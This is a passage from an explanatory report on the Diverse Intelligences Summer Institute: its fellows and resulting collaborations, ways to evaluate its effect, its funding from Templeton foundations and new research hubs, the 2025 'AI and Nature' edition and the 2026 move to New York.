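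At least three of the paper's eight authors appear on DISI's lists of fellows. Ben Falandays, a cognitive scientist, is listed for 2019 and 2022, Rorot for 2019 and Roope Kaaronen for 2022. Kaaronen studies rules of thumb among Finnish mushroom foragers and the body measurements that people use to build kayaks. He came to DISI without a project but offered collective behaviour as one of three themes he would like to work on with others. The authors submitted the paper in December 2022.

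It is therefore plausible that some of them met at DISI, though people with such similar interests can meet in other ways. The idea was also not new to Falandays, who in the 2019 profile already described cognition as emerging from interactions among systems at several scales, and was building a computer model of how cultural artefacts evolve. If DISI contributed, it may have done so more by introducing people than by changing their ideas.

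*A transdisciplinary view on curiosity beyond linguistic humans* (Forss, Ciria and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on curiosity in animals, infants and artificial intelligence. The team observes that researchers have mainly divided the subject into humans with language and everyone else. Sofia Forss, the lead author, was a DISI fellow in 2021, and Saein Lee, another author, is on the 2022 list, with curiosity in humans and other primates as a side project. Their shared membership suggests that DISI may have contributed to this paper too, but neither needed the institute to become interested in curiosity.

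The best-documented research link involves senior people. Foster told the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) that Cartmill was starting a project on joy in different species with a network of people formed through the Diverse Intelligences Summits and similar events. Cartmill said the project involved dolphins, parrots and primates. Work on the nature and evolution of positive emotion later appeared among the resources that Olyrod lists under TWCF's second grant. By a director's account, then, the meetings helped bring a research team together, although one of the team's members was running them.

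### What the organisers promised to measure

Olyrod reports that, under the 2018 grant, the directors would measure each year's DISI by its success in changing participants' concepts of intelligence and in incubating interdisciplinary projects and new collaborations. In the later grant from the John Templeton Foundation, they promised to measure projects and collaborations and to collect feedback on the faculty and activities, but no longer included changes in participants' concepts.

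A survey may not reliably show whether the institute changes how participants think about intelligence. Organisers could ask them to define it on the first and last days, but after three weeks of lectures on many kinds of intelligence, participants would know which answer the organisers wanted. The survey could also miss changes that nobody had thought to ask about, and a numerical score would not show how someone's thinking had changed. Borokini, for example, arrived worried that she didn't belong because her research had moved from AI to the avatars people use online. After discussing this with Sofiia Rappe, a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy and linguistics, she came to see the ability and desire to change shape as a form of intelligence, one that many animals display when they adapt to their surroundings.

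Projects and collaborations are easier to count, but some counts are more useful than others. Everyone has to join a project, so the number presented on the last day mostly reflects that requirement. It would be better to count how many teams were still working together a year later, and better still to count how many finished something. The follow-on grants for the most promising projects make the number of teams still together more relevant, but they also change what it means, because funding gives a team a reason to stay together.

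TWCF also invited Worldview Studio, a collective of brain and behavioural scientists, designers and multimedia producers led by Brie Linkenhoker, to assess the whole Diverse Intelligences initiative. According to TWCF's announcement, the assessment would cover the initiative's outputs, outcomes and impacts, and how the foundation had brought the community together and chosen what to study. Worldview Studio would also collect stories from grantees about how taking part was shaping their understanding of intelligence. Such stories can explain how a programme affects people, but grantees have a reason to speak well of a foundation that may fund them again. The assessment also covers much more than DISI.

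In their own study of the field, the directors planned to add qualitative research to the map drawn from publication records. Foster said that he and Cartmill were treating science, and the science of diverse intelligences in particular, as a case of collective intelligence, in which organisation lets many people do together what none could do alone. Two of the resources on the grant's page fit this plan. One proposes a text-mining method for finding topics that have appeared or vanished in a very interdisciplinary literature. The other concerns a tool that would read the scientific literature and suggest new research directions suited to a particular scientist. A map made with such methods could show that people in different disciplines had begun to work together after 2016. To show that TWCF's money was the reason, the team would also need to compare the field with similar ones that the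 foundation did not fund.

### Would they have done it anyway?

It is hard to tell how much the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute (DISI) contributed to its participants' successes. Its call for 2026 seeks scholars who already want to do interdisciplinary, collaborative research, and Cartmill told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the people in the community have a "hunger" to explore and connect with other areas. Choosing such people is sensible if the aim is a good summer, but they would probably have collaborated more than their colleagues without DISI. Some were also well established before they attended. When Vukosi Marivate came in 2019, he already held a chair in data science at the University of Pretoria and was helping to organise Africa's largest machine-learning workshop. Michael Garfield, who attended as a storyteller in 2021, hosted the Santa Fe Institute's podcast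 *Complexity*, but he was working for that institute before he went to DISI.

Some participants are less committed. Doğan applied because she saw that the deadline had been extended and she had no significant plans for the summer. Participants like her are useful for judging the programme because it has more room to change what they do. Still, she had recently published on AI and the environment, a subject close to that year's theme.

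The organisers could get a fairer comparison from their own applications. They could rank the applicants, admit the strongest, and fill the remaining places by lottery among those who were nearly tied. Some years later they could compare how often the winners and losers of the lottery had published with people from other disciplines. Both groups would have been equally keen to attend, so a large difference would be good evidence that attending DISI had an effect.

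A second test would not require turning anyone away. Suppose that 45 participants spend the first evenings in nine randomly chosen discussion groups of five. Of the 990 possible pairs of participants, 90 will have shared a group. If these 90 later work together at a higher rate than the other 900, the early conversations must have helped, since chance decided who had them. Few pairs write a paper together, so the organisers would have to combine data from several years. Experiments on scientific meetings are practical. Boudreau and colleagues published a field experiment in 2017 on the effort of searching for collaborators, and Zajdela and colleagues have studied conferences where organisers assign people to interact. DISI's directors were already planning to work with the publication data, so they would mostly need to record who was in each group.

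## New money, a new place and more artificial intelligence, 2024 to 2026

Tracking participants for years requires long-term funding, and DISI's first funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, is winding down its work in the field. The foundation announced in *TWCF Launches Three Global Diverse Intelligences Research Hubs* (October 2025) that its decade-long Diverse Intelligences priority was nearing the end of active grantmaking. It also announced nearly $2.8 million for three research hubs, which it hopes will support young researchers and hold the community together after its own grants stop.

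### Three hubs and a new sponsor

That sum is only slightly more than TWCF's second grant for DISI, in 2018, and it has to support centres on three continents.

- At Macquarie University in Sydney, the hub's director is Andrew Barron, who presented the theory of cognitive evolution at the 2023 Summit. It plans short fellowships and workshops, and research on subjects such as how institutions respond to AI.
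- At Princeton, Tom Griffiths, Tania Lombrozo and Sarah-Jane Leslie will compare human minds with machines. They want to know how people manage to learn efficiently and generalise flexibly where AI systems still struggle. They also plan to test AI with methods from psychology, much as Jacy Reese Anthis proposed on DISI's 2022 wiki.
- At St Andrews, Josep Call and Amanda Seed lead the Global Research Centre for Diverse Intelligences (GRCDI), whose planned themes run from plants and swarms to artificial general intelligence. It works with Indiana University, where Foster and Cartmill run a related research programme, and the two universities intend to share the cost of postdoctoral fellowships.

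The St Andrews hub matters most to DISI because TWCF named it as the institute's host. According to the University of St Andrews' *Funding success for the Global Centre for Diverse Intelligences* (2025), the hub received $1.19 million, which is more than two fifths of the total. It planned to spend half of this on seed grants. TWCF also continues to fund Foster's research. At Indiana, he directs *Building Diverse Intelligences through Compositionality and Mechanism Design*, a two-year project that began in August 2025 with a grant of $1,157,767. The project is separate from DISI and is on systems whose many different parts interact to produce adaptive behaviour.

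The institute now runs on a grant from the John Templeton Foundation (JTF) to Indiana University. Cooperrider credited this grant in *Many Minds* around the start of 2025. JTF agreed to support a plan for a three-week DISI at St Andrews every year, with 40 academics and 5 storytellers, the same numbers as in TWCF's 2018 plan. The new plan adds grants for teams after the institute and a search for partners to share the cost. The directors promised to write pitch materials and hold a showcase where possible funders could meet leading members of the community.

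DISI's directors have good reason to look for other donors. Both foundations go back to Sir John Templeton, so DISI has changed sponsors without finding a large one outside the Templeton charities, as far as its public credits show. The directors hope that Many Minds will attract donors from industry and philanthropy. The podcast has found other kinds of partner. Cooperrider made the episode *The natural history of linguistic diversity* (2026) with the Cognitive Science Society, which had just given its guest, Damián Blasi, an early-career award. Blasi is a DISI alumnus who studies how languages differ and argues that cognitive science relies too heavily on English speakers.

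Participants have started to cover some of the cost. The call that Meredith posted for the pilot offered full funding. By 2024 DISI paid for lodging and most meals but asked participants to seek travel money from their universities or employers. It offered a limited number of scholarships to those who needed them. A doctoral student in a rich department will hardly notice the difference, but a freelance musician, or a researcher at a university with no travel budget, may well decide not to apply. Over several years this could change who comes.

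JTF will spend more than $60 million over three years on its Intelligence Venture, over twenty times what TWCF gave the hubs. The venture funds work on questions such as whether human intelligence is unique and whether intelligence could exist in forms beyond our current understanding. ASU (Arizona State University) advertised it to its researchers in 2026. First inquiries were due by 15 July 2026, and applicants invited to continue had until 4 December to submit a full proposal. DISI's subject fits the venture's questions closely, but so does many other people's work, and the competition is open to theoretical, experimental and public-facing projects in any of the foundation's six funding areas.

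### What a grant adds to three weeks

After a DISI team presents its project, its members return to jobs that reward them for other work. JTF's money is meant to help the best teams continue their projects. A pilot grant can pay for a first round of data, access to an archive or computing time. Larger project grants go to the most promising teams so that they can finish and publish their work, which they then present at a later DISI.

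Anthis's idea of studying language models by their behaviour is an example of what this could change. In two weeks a team could draft the theoretical paper he had in mind. With a pilot grant, it could also buy enough computing time to try a theory-of-mind test on several models, using newly written versions in case the standard ones were in the training data. A project grant might then pay for the slow part, getting ethical approval and giving matching tests to children. Having to return and present would give the team a deadline, and the next year's participants would see a finished project before starting their own.

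Before the JTF grant, DISI had already promised alumni access to funding opportunities for future projects, in the call that AAPA posted for 2021. Neither JTF nor DISI seems to have announced any winners of the new grants, so it is too early to say whether the grants sustain projects that would otherwise lapse.

St Andrews has a separate scheme that DISI teams could also use. GRCDI's *Pre-call announcement* (2025) offered six grants of up to £40,000 each, from the TWCF money, for projects lasting 12 to 18 months and due to start between August and October 2026. Researchers up to ten years past their doctorate could lead a project, and applicants did not have to be members of the centre or to have attended DISI. Six projects are too few for a useful comparison with DISI's own grants, but a larger number could show whether teams that met at the institute did better with similar money than teams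 that met elsewhere.

### "AI and Nature", July 2025

In 2024 DISI began to give each edition a special focus, with extra faculty and a working group. The first was "Formal Foundations of Intelligence", meaning mathematical, computational and philosophical work on what underlies both biological and artificial intelligence. According to the call that UBC posted, the 2025 focus was "AI and the Natural World", which covered how AI can help people understand animals, plants and ecosystems, and how studying living systems can lead to new directions for AI.

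That edition ran in St Andrews from 6 to 27 July 2025, and Amelia Lee Doğan described it for the University of Washington under the name "AI and Nature". She met about fifty fellows, as well as artists working in photography, science communication and sustainable fashion, so the group was somewhat larger than JTF's plan of 45. Many of the fellows studied cognitive science, AI or animal cognition. Some ordered wooden apparatus for experiments on babies, some sat with bonobos in zoos, and others travelled to record bats. Doğan was used to colleagues whose work was fairly similar to her own, and this variety took her well beyond her academic comfort zone.

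The lectures she mentions were as varied as the participants. Besides the ones on button-pressing dogs and the theory of computation, she heard about complexity science and about drawing as a tool for thinking. None of the topics she lists is obviously about AI and nature together. The focus on AI and nature seems to have added to the usual mix without replacing it. This is consistent with the call, in which the organisers told applicants that most participants would have no connection to the focus.

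Doğan's team of six worked on fairytales, wolves and the computer analysis of text, which was closer to the theme. Such a team could identify the words storytellers use around wolves in hundreds of tales, and a member who studied animals could compare that description with how wolves behave. Doğan does not explain what her team asked or found, so her account is better evidence that DISI brings together unlikely collaborators than that their projects are good.

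The organisers' call describes the focus as what AI and living things can teach us about each other, but leaves out whether AI is good for the living things. Borokini had made a similar complaint about ethics two years before. Doğan's own research also points to this omission. She had recently published a paper contrasting how developers of AI for sustainability think about their work with the views of climate and environmental advocates.

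### How much more AI?

AI was still one of DISI's three themes in 2025, and the wording had hardly changed. The 2018 call mentioned AI's "social/philosophical implications", and later calls mentioned its "broader implications". But the yearly focus changed to include AI in both 2024 and 2025, which gave it more teaching time and a working group.

DISI's faculty list, *Faculty & Staff*, is harder to use as evidence because it combines all the editions. It includes Raia Hadsell, Jessica Hamrick and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, and Ida Momennejad and Hoifung Poon of Microsoft, but any of them may have taught in the early years.

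Between mid-January and late April 2026, Cooperrider released six new episodes of Many Minds and two repeats. Two of the new episodes were about AI, and the others were about metaphor, kissing, partnerships between species, and cave art. In the first AI episode, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through seven common metaphors for AI and discussed how they influence law and policy.

In the second, the psychologists Mike Frank and Gary Lupyan asked what AI can teach us about the human mind. Large language models often rival adults in their command of language, but they need orders of magnitude more data than people do. Some researchers therefore train small models, called BabyLMs, on roughly as much language as a person encounters. If such a model learns grammar, children may need less inborn knowledge of it than many linguists have supposed. If it fails, that suggests children have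 some advantage the model lacks, such as inborn knowledge, or eyes, hands and someone to talk to. Frank and Lupyan also considered what the abilities of AI systems without bodies imply about how much human thought depends on having a body.

At the pilot, Michael Osborne had lectured on how computers might affect employment. Frank and Lupyan were using a computer program as evidence about the mind, as other DISI researchers use apes or infants. One lecture and one podcast are not enough to show a trend, but the Princeton hub's plans also point to one.

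### From St Andrews to the Finger Lakes

JTF's plan was for DISI to meet at St Andrews every year, and in October 2025 TWCF also named St Andrews as the host. But DISI announced that the 2026 institute would take place at Hobart and William Smith Colleges, in the Finger Lakes region of New York, from 21 June to 11 July. It gave no reason for the change in its notice.

The move changed who had to travel. DISI's faculty list has 15 people from St Andrews, among them Call, Seed and the primatologist Cat Hobaiter, and nobody from Hobart and William Smith. For an edition in New York, the organisers had to bring the St Andrews researchers across the Atlantic or do without them. Participants who lived in North America had a shorter journey, which matters more now that many have to cover their own fares. But Doğan, who came from Seattle, had found it "refreshing to be outside of the US academic environment"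 in 2025.

Applications for 2026 were open by 11 March, when Cooperrider told listeners not to put off applying. No participant seems to have published an account of the 2026 institute yet, so there is none to compare with Borokini's and Doğan's descriptions of St Andrews.

The organisers have not said where DISI will go next, and its home page listed no dates for 2027 in mid-September 2026. Calls for applications tend to come out in the new year, so this is not a bad sign in itself. The pilot's call appeared on 16 January 2018, and in both 2024 and 2025 the organisers began to review applications on 1 March. The people and the money also seem to be in place. Cooperrider was still crediting the JTF grant in August 2026, and in October he introduced Foster and Cartmill as the current directors in *Culture, from birth to death (metal)* (Cooperrider, 2026).

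The next Diverse Intelligences Summit, by contrast, is already scheduled for 6 to 8 August 2027 in St Andrews, according to *Save The Date* from the Global Research Centre for Diverse Intelligences (GRCDI). GRCDI had earlier planned it for July, and each team with one of its small grants must send at least one member. The summit is easy to confuse with DISI because many of the same people go to both, but it is an ordinary conference, where researchers register and submit an abstract if they want to give a talk. Princeton's Natural and Artificial Minds initiative hosted the 2026 summit. GRCDI's *DI Summit 2026* advertised talks, roundtables and posters, with Mitchell and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith among the main speakers.

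The University of St Andrews also runs its own summer course called Diverse Intelligences, which is not part of either event. University staff teach it, and past topics have included the wisdom of crowds and causal reasoning in animals and language models. Students work on a group research project and receive a certificate.
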